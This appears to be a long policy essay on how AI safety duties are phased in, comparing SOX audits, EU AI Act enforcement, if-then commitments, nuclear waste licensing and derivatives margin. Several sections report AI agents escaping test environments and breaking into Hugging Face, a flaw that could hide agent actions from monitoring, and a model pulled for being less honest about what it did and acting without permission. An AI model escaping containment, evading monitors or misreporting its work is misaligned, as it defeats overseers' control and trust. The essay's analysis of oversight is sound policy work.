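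Smaller companies, broadly those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, were originally due to follow for financial years ending from April 2005. The SEC postponed their audits six times, finally to years ending from June 2010. When it announced the last delay in October 2009, it said there would be no more. In July 2010, Congress permanently exempted these companies in the Dodd-Frank Act. Their managers have had to assess the controls since the financial years ending from December 2007, and still do, but no auditor has to check the assessment.

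Cost caused the delays. In 2003 the SEC expected the managers' part of the work to cost an average of $91,000 a year. Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 mostly large companies in 2005 and found an average first-year bill of $4.36 million, including the audit. The two figures cover different work and different companies, but the gap alarmed smaller firms. In 2007 the audit overseer replaced its standard with one that let auditors focus on the riskiest controls. A 2009 study by SEC staff found that the average cost for audited companies then fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million. Smaller companies would therefore have entered a cheaper system than large companies had, which is one of the main benefits of staging by size.

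The evidence on exempt companies is mixed:

- The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal policy for Congress, reported in *Internal Controls* (2013) that exempt companies generally had to correct their published accounts at a higher rate than audited ones. Some of the difference may exist because small companies employ fewer accountants.
- Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Against that they set $719 million in lower earnings at companies that left weak controls unrepaired. They also estimated that share prices were slow to fall by $935 million because companies hadn't disclosed their weaknesses. The estimates depend on a statistical model of which companies had undisclosed weaknesses.
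- Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies on either side of the $75 million line. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance lowered their market value on balance. He studied the early years, when costs were highest.

The findings of Ge, Koester and McVay bear directly on laws like SB 53, under which companies also assess themselves and publish the results. Many of the exempt companies in their study apparently reported sound controls when an auditor would have found otherwise, even though managers knew that a false statement could bring legal trouble.

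*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies below the threshold stayed small to avoid the audit, for example by investing less or paying out more cash to shareholders. An AI developer is unlikely to turn away revenue to stay under a $500 million threshold, but it could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay under a threshold of 10²⁶.

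### Whether size tracks risk in AI

A company's size roughly limits how much its shareholders can lose. If the public holds $60 million of its shares, a fraud cannot cost those shareholders more than $60 million. Size is a poorer guide to how likely fraud is. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined American cases over ten years and found that the typical company involved had slightly less than $100 million in revenue. An exemption for small companies can still make sense, because the losses it allows are limited.

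There is no such ceiling for AI. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm may be many times what its developer is worth. The best argument for the AI thresholds is that auditors are scarce. Auditing forty developers would take 200 person-years annually, at the five person-years per audit assumed earlier. If only a few audits are possible, they should probably go to the companies with the most capable models, and those companies are mostly large.

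The revenue test selects them less well than the computing test. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no customers could pay for several such runs. Money from investors isn't revenue, so in California the start-up would have to report on its models and on incidents but would not need a framework, and in Illinois it would be exempt from the audit. SB 53 does count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid its duties by moving a model into a small subsidiary.

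A different weakness of the computing test is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many, far below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of its ability with far less computing. The threshold would still cover the most capable models of 2028, but not a model from another developer that matched the most dangerous ones of 2026.

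The EU's rules are broader. They presume that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. As CSIS notes, they also let the Commission designate smaller models, which in principle covers efficient small models, but someone has to notice them first. A regulator could try to find them by testing a sample each year. Ten audits at AAL-1 would cost $3 million to $6 million on the estimates given earlier, and would show whether the threshold still separated the dangerous models from the rest.

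OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the best-known incidents of summer 2026, but this may be weak support for starting with large developers. Both companies have staff who can investigate an incident and write it up, while a small developer may report no incidents only because nobody there was looking for them. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that other companies had also had incidents and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

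### A year of duties without penalties

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect before they could be enforced. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

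This legacy exemption ends on a stated date, unlike the one for most high-risk systems sold to private users. Its effect is also limited because the leading developers often replace their main models. Old models with published weights are an exception, since users may run their own copies for years.

The Commission's AI Office used the year to hold technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained how they assess and reduce risk, and officials asked for improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as its preferred first tool, even after August 2026. Most of the leading developers, though not Meta, had also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic,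 Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

The Code goes further than the law on outside checks. CSIS notes that the AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluation, while the Code's signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, unless the models are no riskier than safe ones already available. But Virkkunen told reporters that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts. Signatories would find this hard to dispute, though Meta, which did not sign the Code, might dispute it.

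Some firms seem to have done very little during the year without penalties. Developers must publish a summary of the material used to train a model, and anyone can check whether a summary exists. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the informal dialogues when the enforcement powers took effect. Some may have offered only older models, which don't have to comply until 2027. Even so, cooperation worked best with companies that were already willing to talk.

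### What the Commission did with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. In one set, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked the companies without training summaries to supply them and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

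The break-ins by AI agents soon became the main issue. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed.

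Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A regulator's power to punish a company for not reporting an incident doesn't help much if neither of them has noticed the incident.

By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who expected proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

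A case would be legally uncertain because the agents escaped during internal tests and the AI Act exempts research. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the enforcement powers do not cover internal testing, the stage at which the summer's worst incidents happened.

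On paper, the AI Office can demand far more access than most outside evaluators have obtained by agreement. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the office to require a model's weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The office can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

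The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission wants 38 more staff, but the EU has to approve them in its 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Extra capacity for testing models was also due after the powers took effect. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen aimed to have it working by 2027.

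So far the Commission has mostly asked companies questions and read their answers. This is still disclosure, but companies can now be fined for misleading replies. Four months is too little time to judge enforcement as weak, since regulators normally gather information before they open a case. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that pressed for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also has a political reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

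### When the next step never comes

The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on the date set in the original law, but the audit of small American companies and the move to reasonable assurance for sustainability reports never happened. One plausible reason is that both would have charged honest companies. A developer that already complies loses little when penalties begin, but an honest small company would have had to pay for an audit of its controls, and an honest sustainability reporter for a deeper audit, so both proposals had opponents who had done nothing wrong. Large American companies had already paid for their own audits and had no strong reason to fight for extending them to others.

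The legal design probably mattered as well. The enforcement powers needed no further decision to take effect, whereas the SEC could move the date for small companies by changing its own rule, and reasonable assurance depended on a future assessment. But even a date set in law can be postponed, as the EU did with its high-risk duties.

Stopping can be the right decision if the first step shows high costs and small benefits. The SEC made this argument in 2020, when it exempted more companies from the audit of internal controls, mainly those with less than $100 million in revenue. It estimated that each would save about $210,000 a year, or about 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million. It also argued that these companies tend to have simpler accounts and would still face other checks, including the ordinary audit of their financial statements. Critics could dispute the conclusion,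 but the SEC had more than a decade of data on thousands of companies.

A legislature deciding whether to extend AI audits will have much less evidence. Suppose that a thorough audit has a 5% chance of uncovering a serious problem at a developer. The chance that all eight audits in a year find nothing is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. After three years and 24 audits, it is still 29%. A legislature that stopped after one year without findings would mostly be reacting to luck, and shallow audits would make such years more common. The costs will be known once the first invoices arrive, so the case for stopping will look strong before anyone can measure the benefits.

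Auditors can shorten that wait by recording smaller failures, such as a skipped test or a safeguard that staff switched off without approval. If each audit had a 50% chance of finding at least one such failure, eight audits would have about a 0.4% chance of finding none. Counting these failures cannot prove that audits prevent catastrophes, but lawmakers would know within a year or two whether developers follow their own safety plans.

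## Holding back the activity until its safety can be checked

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it has completed its trials and regulators have decided the medicine is safe. Until then, the medicine earns nothing. Under the same arrangement, an AI developer would have to wait to train or release a model until somebody could check the safeguards the model needs.

The other ways of phasing in a duty let the activity continue while the duty is delayed. In the earlier example, the public then faces serious risk for at least twelve months without a duty that can be checked. If developers must instead hold back the models that create the risk until checking is possible, the public avoids the risk during that time, but the developers lose a year's income from the models.

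### What a developer gains by checking sooner

If a model would earn its developer $100 million a month, a testing method that ends the wait six months sooner is worth $600 million to the company. Under a capacity trigger, the same company would gain if the method arrived late.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small pause of this kind. The company suspended internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions.

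But lost income also gives a developer a reason to declare its checks adequate too soon. Suppose another month of testing would cost the developer $100 million and lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The month would save the public $500 million in expected damages, so the developer should wait. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion, waiting saves it only $50 million in expected damages. It would lose less money by releasing the model now, which makes it a poor judge of when the wait should end.

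### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, gave an early general account of the idea, which he had helped the evaluator METR to develop. He has since joined Anthropic, whose president is his wife. His main example has four steps:

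1. **Set a capability threshold.** The model can advise a person with a college education but no relevant expertise so well that the person has a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have $50,000 and six months.
2. **Test for it.** Evaluators try to find out whether a model is close to the threshold, and they make a serious effort to bring out its full ability.
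3. **Require safeguards.** The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them.
4. **Stop if the safeguards are missing.** The developer may not release the model or even store it. In practice it would have to pause training when tests show that the threshold is near.

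The test is the hardest step. Ideally, volunteers would try to make the weapon with the model's help, and evaluators would compare their results with those of volunteers working without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely. It would also be slow. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of users succeed, at least 29 volunteers would have to try, and all of them would have to fail. If each spent six months trying, that would take 14.5 person-years.

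Developers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that can't answer them is unlikely to be a useful adviser in a laboratory. If a model answers them well, evaluators still don't know whether it could guide a novice through the practical work. Karnofsky suggests intermediate tests, such as laboratory work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous pathogen, but they take longer and cost more.

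He thought such commitments could appeal both to people who expect dangerous models soon and to people who don't, because the second group would expect to pay for little more than tests. He also expected them to help companies plan, since a developer that foresees a dangerous capability in two years knows when its security has to be ready. But he warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped regulation could follow once the practices had matured, perhaps after about two years.

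### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first prominent commitment of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not apply the safeguards that its models' capabilities required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later found conditions for halting development in the policies of three companies.

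The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and stronger filters to stop it from helping with weapons. It applied these safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic announced no training pause under the pledge, so nobody saw whether it would accept a long and costly one.

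Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. It promises instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Outsiders can criticise those reports, as METR did, but their criticism doesn't oblige the company to stop.

Anthropic's reasons were that it could not tell from tests whether some models had crossed a threshold, that governments had not followed with rules for all developers, and that the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, might be impossible for any company to provide alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

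Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but feared that danger could now build up gradually without a single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition also makes restraint least likely in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners, and it lets Anthropic judge for itself whether it has a significant lead.

Other critics think the AI safety movement focused too much on company policies and should have pressed governments for direct limits, such as strict liability or a moratorium on data centres. Defenders reply that campaigns to slow AI directly achieved even less, while testing for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to them influenced California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. They are probably right about that influence. But SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, and the company can remove a promise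 to stop from that framework, so a requirement to hold back the activity did not become law.

Rivals' behaviour is a stronger reason for removing the pledge than the uncertainty of the tests. In 2025 Anthropic responded to the same uncertainty by adding safeguards. A company could likewise pause when it can't rule out danger, although this rule might halt its work for years if the tests don't improve.

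Anthropic has since delayed training without having pledged to do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, mentions that the company delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for new frontier models. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A voluntary delay still gives time for safety work, but outsiders could not have counted on this one and would have had no grounds to object if Anthropic had cut it to one week.

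### How OpenAI's pauses ended

OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability. Later it stopped again.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Work it did or planned before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, in August | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments; extended its monitoring |
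| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 28 August | Smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards |
| Training of its most capable models, from 20 September | 1 October | Teams of AI agents tried to break out; staff repaired the flaws they found |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the August pause. They continued partly because OpenAI wanted to learn from them before starting the largest run. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted more evidence of alignment first, but it did not specify what test result would be enough. OpenAI restarted the run ten days later, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

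OpenAI did spend heavily on verification capacity. Its new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. A company would have little commercial reason to add that computing if it could continue the activity without it.

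OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after eleven days. It also cut the training environments off from the live internet. Models now use a saved copy of the web instead, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

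This was evidence about containment, but OpenAI produced and judged it itself, and announced the result on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported other flaws from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

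Finding and fixing many flaws does not show how many remain, but two teams searching separately can provide an estimate. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 of those were found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. Teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. An outside team with different tools would therefore improve the estimate even if it found few new flaws.

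OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the company's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Tests for these faults existed, and OpenAI acted on the results. But customers dislike these faults too, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

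### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the structured argument for a system's safety that auditors would examine at AAL-2. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a given context, so a case for one use of a model does not cover another.

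A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so a regulator does not first have to prove that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied safety cases to development as well as release, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

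The main claim for a training run might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. One supporting claim could be that the model has at most a 5% chance of escaping its closed environment, and another that monitors would miss at most 10% of escapes. Multiplying these gives at most a 0.5% chance of an unnoticed escape. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If monitors would miss half of such a model's escapes, the figure rises to 2.5%. A good safety case therefore has to include support for how the claims are combined, as well as for each claim.

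OpenAI's guidelines are most detailed on who decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), someone from another team looks for flaws in the case for the run and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the argument. The run should pause automatically if staff don't respond to a serious alert in time.

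Under the guidelines, only people who work for OpenAI can veto a run, though the company's board committee on safety can see the documents. thezvi calls the list far better than current practice and would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff. He also thinks a developer should treat attempted misconduct as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That would give auditors more to count, since attempts are likely to be more common than successful escapes.

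OpenAI acknowledges that its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not govern use inside the company or release to the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. The company therefore proposed to require documents now and rigorous safety cases once it knows how to write them.

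By November the practice had widened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It acknowledges that the new requirements slow releases. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, doubts that such procedures are enough. He resigned and argued that the rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If he is right, the reviewers with vetoes will be under pressure to use them rarely.

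### Reactors licensed on a forecast

In the 1970s, American regulators had to decide whether to keep licensing nuclear reactors when no country had a permanent place to put the spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it could determine that safe permanent disposal was possible.

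In 1977 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that their waste could be disposed of safely. It said it would not license reactors unless it had reasonable confidence that the waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely", and that it had this confidence. Companies could build reactors because the NRC predicted that safe disposal would become available.

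Minnesota and a New England environmental group then challenged permits that let two plants store more spent fuel on site. In *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington left the permits in force but told the NRC to examine its prediction. The NRC had to consider whether an off-site solution would be available by 2007 to 2009, when the plants' licences ran out, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants after that. It published its answer, known as the waste confidence decision, in 1984 and revised it twice.

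| Year of the decision | When the NRC expected a permanent repository |
|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007 to 2009 |
| 1990 | By 2025 |
| 2010 | "When necessary" |

Between the first two decisions, six years passed and the expected date moved by at least sixteen.

Congress had tried to make the prediction come true with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, under which the Department of Energy signed contracts to start taking the waste by 31 January 1998. In return, power companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, or about $8 million a year for a large reactor. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which the state opposed. The department missed the 1998 date, applied for a licence for the site in 2008 and tried to withdraw the application two years later. The United States still has no permanent repository for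 spent fuel from power stations.

The power companies sued for breach of contract and won. By September 2024 the government had paid them about $11 billion, mainly for the cost of storing fuel it should have collected, and it expected to owe tens of billions more. The payments did not get the fuel collected, and because they come from a general federal fund for legal judgments, the department that missed the date did not have to pay from its own budget.

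Several states and other groups challenged the 2010 decision. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the same appeals court struck it down because the NRC had not examined the environmental effects of never getting a repository. The court also found the NRC's study of leaks and fires in storage pools inadequate. The judges wrote that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

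The NRC then stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years. Existing reactors kept running, including those whose owners had applied for renewal in time. In 2014 the NRC replaced the waste confidence decision with a rule on continued storage. The rule is based on a study of what would happen if the fuel stayed in storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another 100 years after that, or for ever. The court upheld this approach in 2016.

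The new rule relies more on what can be checked now, since inspectors can already examine a storage cask. It still includes a forecast, because the study assumes that people will keep maintaining the sites and replacing the casks about every hundred years.

### Present capacity or a forecast of it

In 1976, California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that there was a demonstrated and federally approved way to dispose of the waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, and the commission has never made that finding.

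Under the NRC's approach, reactors could run whether or not anyone built a repository, and the NRC faced few consequences if its forecast was wrong. California's rule avoided that weakness, but it has blocked new reactors for half a century because of a problem that no power company could solve alone. It may also have led the state to burn more gas. A rule that holds back an activity until the necessary capacity exists works best when the people it restricts can build that capacity themselves.

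OpenAI's September pause met that condition, since its own engineers could strengthen the closed environments. In its August statement, the company also predicted that AI models would soon do most security work and let its safeguards keep up with new capabilities. Under California's reasoning, OpenAI would not start a dangerous run until the models had demonstrably done that work, whereas the NRC's 1977 reasoning would let it start because it expected them to.

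A developer that trains a model before its safeguards exist can still delete it, whereas a reactor's owner can't get rid of spent fuel. That makes relying on a forecast somewhat safer in AI, as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. But once the model is trained, the developer has already paid for the training and needs only a favorable forecast to start earning income from it.

But a complete halt can prevent the research needed to lift it. Safety researchers may need more capable models to discover how such models fail, whereas engineers could study waste disposal without more reactors. OpenAI's smaller runs were a reasonable compromise. A law could take the same approach by allowing research below a set scale, in a closed environment, while holding back larger runs and release.

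### What waiting alone achieves

The main objection to holding back is that a developer or country that waits merely lets less careful rivals move ahead. To address this, Karnofsky suggested escape clauses that would let a company drop its commitments if a rival without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

Whether a developer reduces risk by waiting alone depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose seven developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a more careful eighth has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.1%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 13.2%. If its customers and staff then move to a rival and double that rival's risk to 4%, it rises to 15.0%. The objection is right in the last case, but someone has to show that the rival would become that much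 more dangerous.

Some of the benefit of a pause doesn't depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's agents could not break out of a training run that OpenAI had stopped. A short pause also takes away little of a developer's lead. A year-long pause would outlast a three-month lead, but a developer with that lead can wait eleven days and still be well ahead, so even the weaker condition in Anthropic's version 3.0 could permit a useful delay.

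One developer's restraint may also lead others to hold back. After OpenAI cancelled its release, thezvi suggested that Anthropic should hold back its largest new models until the end of the year unless OpenAI or another rival caught up. He did not want Anthropic to announce this, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down. A statute requiring every developer to wait would avoid that problem domestically, but binding foreign developers would require an international agreement.

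OpenAI now argues for common rules by pointing to what developers lose when they pause. On 30 November 2026 it proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To cross the first threshold, a developer would have to show it can reliably monitor its model. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

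OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

Evaluators could fix part of this fairly easily by running every company's model on the same secret text and scoring it per letter, since companies divide text into pieces differently. They would still need other tests for reasoning. Otherwise, a developer could make a model much more dangerous without crossing the threshold that was supposed to make the developer wait.

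## How safety promises differ from financial ones

Many financial promises take effect in stages, and some have stayed on schedule for decades. In 1983 the US Congress scheduled a rise in the retirement age to begin in 2000 and end in 2022, and it never moved the dates. An AI safety duty that starts several years from now lacks most of the features that made these financial promises easy to keep.

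### Savings, pensions and collateral

The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan for workers who want to save more but keep putting it off. A worker agrees now to put part of each future pay rise into a retirement account. The employer deducts the money when the rise arrives, so take-home pay grows more slowly but doesn't fall. *Save more tomorrow* (2004) reports that at the first company to try the plan, 78% of the workers who received the offer joined, and 80% of those stayed in through a fourth pay rise. Over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. The company did not choose the participants at random, so they may have been keener to save than those who declined. But all of them had just turned down a financial adviser's suggestion to save more immediately.

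In 1983, Congress raised the retirement age because Social Security, the public pension system, was running out of money. Without new legislation, the system could not have paid benefits on time from July of that year, according to Svahn and Ross in *Social Security Amendments of 1983*. They put its long-term deficit at 1.80% of taxable payroll, the wages on which workers and employers pay the tax that funds it. Among other changes, the law raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, in steps of two months a year for people who turned 62 between 2000 and 2005 and between 2017 and 2022. The first people affected were about 45 when the law passed. The Social Security Administration's official summary, also titled *Social Security Amendments of 1983*, puts the saving from the higher age at 0.68% of taxable payroll, more than a third of the deficit.

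Banks and other financial firms phased in a different kind of promise after the 2008 financial crisis. They trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. If one side goes bankrupt, the other may lose whatever the contract was worth to it. Regulators therefore agreed that firms must give each other collateral, called margin, for derivatives that do not pass through a clearing house (a company that stands between buyer and seller). Firms exchange variation margin daily to cover what a contract has already gained or lost. Initial margin covers further losses that could build up while the surviving firm replaces the contract.

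The firms with the most derivatives had to exchange initial margin first. The timetable is in the *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025) by the Basel Committee and IOSCO, two international bodies of financial regulators.

| From September | Firms covered, by face value of their uncleared derivatives |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Above €3 trillion |
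| 2017 | Above €2.25 trillion |
| 2018 | Above €1.5 trillion |
| 2019 | Above €0.75 trillion |
| 2021 | Above €50 billion |
| 2022 | Above €8 billion |

This schedule slipped too. According to National Law Review's *Global Regulators Push Back Margin Requirements*, the regulators moved the start from December 2015 to September 2016. In 2019 they added a sixth phase because so many firms were due to join in the fifth. The Association of Corporate Treasurers reports that they then delayed the last two phases by a year because of Covid-19. But they completed the timetable, and in their 2025 review they found no evidence of material problems. Because they were reviewing their own rules, this is weaker evidence than an outside review would be.

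The Basel Committee's *MGN90 Transition* (2020) also exempts firms from posting initial margin on contracts they signed before the rules applied to them. If they extend an old contract to avoid posting margin, it counts as a new one. This exemption covers fewer contracts over time because derivatives expire, whereas a company can keep selling an AI system under the EU's exemption for as long as its design stays the same.

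### What made these promises easy to keep

People could count what each financial promise required, in percentages of pay, months of age or euros. A payroll clerk can check a pension contribution without judging whether the worker has saved "responsibly". Derivatives are harder because two firms may disagree about what a contract is worth, but the industry developed a standard model for calculating initial margin and procedures for settling disputes. The Basel Committee and IOSCO describe a growing business in services that help firms comply, which is some evidence that a legal duty can prompt people to build the capacity to verify compliance.

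Once made, the financial promises required few further decisions. Workers in the savings plan could leave at any time, but they had to ask. Congress would have had to pass another law to stop the retirement age from rising. Officials only had to change a number in the benefit formula to apply each step.

Margin backs a financial promise with collateral. If a firm's contracts lose €2 million in value on Tuesday, the firm hands over €2 million in variation margin, which the other side can keep if the firm fails on Wednesday. The system came under strain in March 2020, when markets fell sharply. The Bank for International Settlements' *BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO finalise analysis of margining practices during the March 2020 market turmoil* reports that clearing houses called for $140 billion in variation margin on the busiest day. Initial margin on uncleared derivatives stayed fairly stable.

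A debtor can also make up for paying late. The 1983 law let Social Security's retirement, disability and hospital funds borrow from one another, as long as they repaid the loans with interest by the end of 1989. This works because one dollar can replace another. If a company misses a $1 million pension contribution that would have earned 5%, paying $1.05 million a year later leaves the fund as well off as if the company had paid on time.

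### Why people accept duties that start later

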